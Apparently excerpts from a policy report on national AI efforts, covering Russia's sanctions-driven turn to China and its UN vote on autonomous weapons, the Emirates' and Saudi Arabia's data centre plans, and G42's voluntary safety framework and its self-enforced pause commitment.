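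Sanctions have slowed Russia's work on AI, and it has turned to China for help. In December 2024 Vladimir Putin ordered his government and Sberbank to work with China on AI. Published Chinese research may be more useful to Russia than formal cooperation, because anyone can use it and sanctions could not stop Russia from learning from it. The large GigaChat model that Sberbank released in November 2025 has the same basic architecture as a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, though Sberbank says it trained its own from scratch.

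### Chosen and forced limits

Russia has shown almost no voluntary restraint, meaning limits it would keep if outside pressure ended. Putin has called for Russian models as a matter of sovereignty, and the government, which already buys smuggled servers, would presumably buy more servers if sanctions ended. In December 2024 Russia was one of three states to vote against a United Nations General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Authoritarian states are not alone in opposing talks on these weapons, since the United States voted against a similar resolution in committee the following year.

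The Emirates chose to give up Chinese technology in exchange for American chips, and the deal lets them build faster. If the United States stopped licensing the chips, Abu Dhabi would have a strong reason to turn back to Chinese suppliers. The threat from Iran will probably change where the Emirates build, but their officials have not lowered the 5-gigawatt target.

Saudi Arabia's PIF has also reduced or delayed some of its enormous building projects because money is tighter, but Humain still plans about 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. The crown prince could cut data centres in the same way, but he has treated AI as one of the things worth protecting.

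G42 comes closest to voluntary restraint. It signed safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and the following year it published a framework for testing whether its models could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The framework requires G42 to pause further development if it cannot secure a dangerous model well enough. This promise resembles those of American companies and has the same weakness, because the developer judges its own compliance. California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but in Abu Dhabi the official with the most authority over G42 also controls the company.
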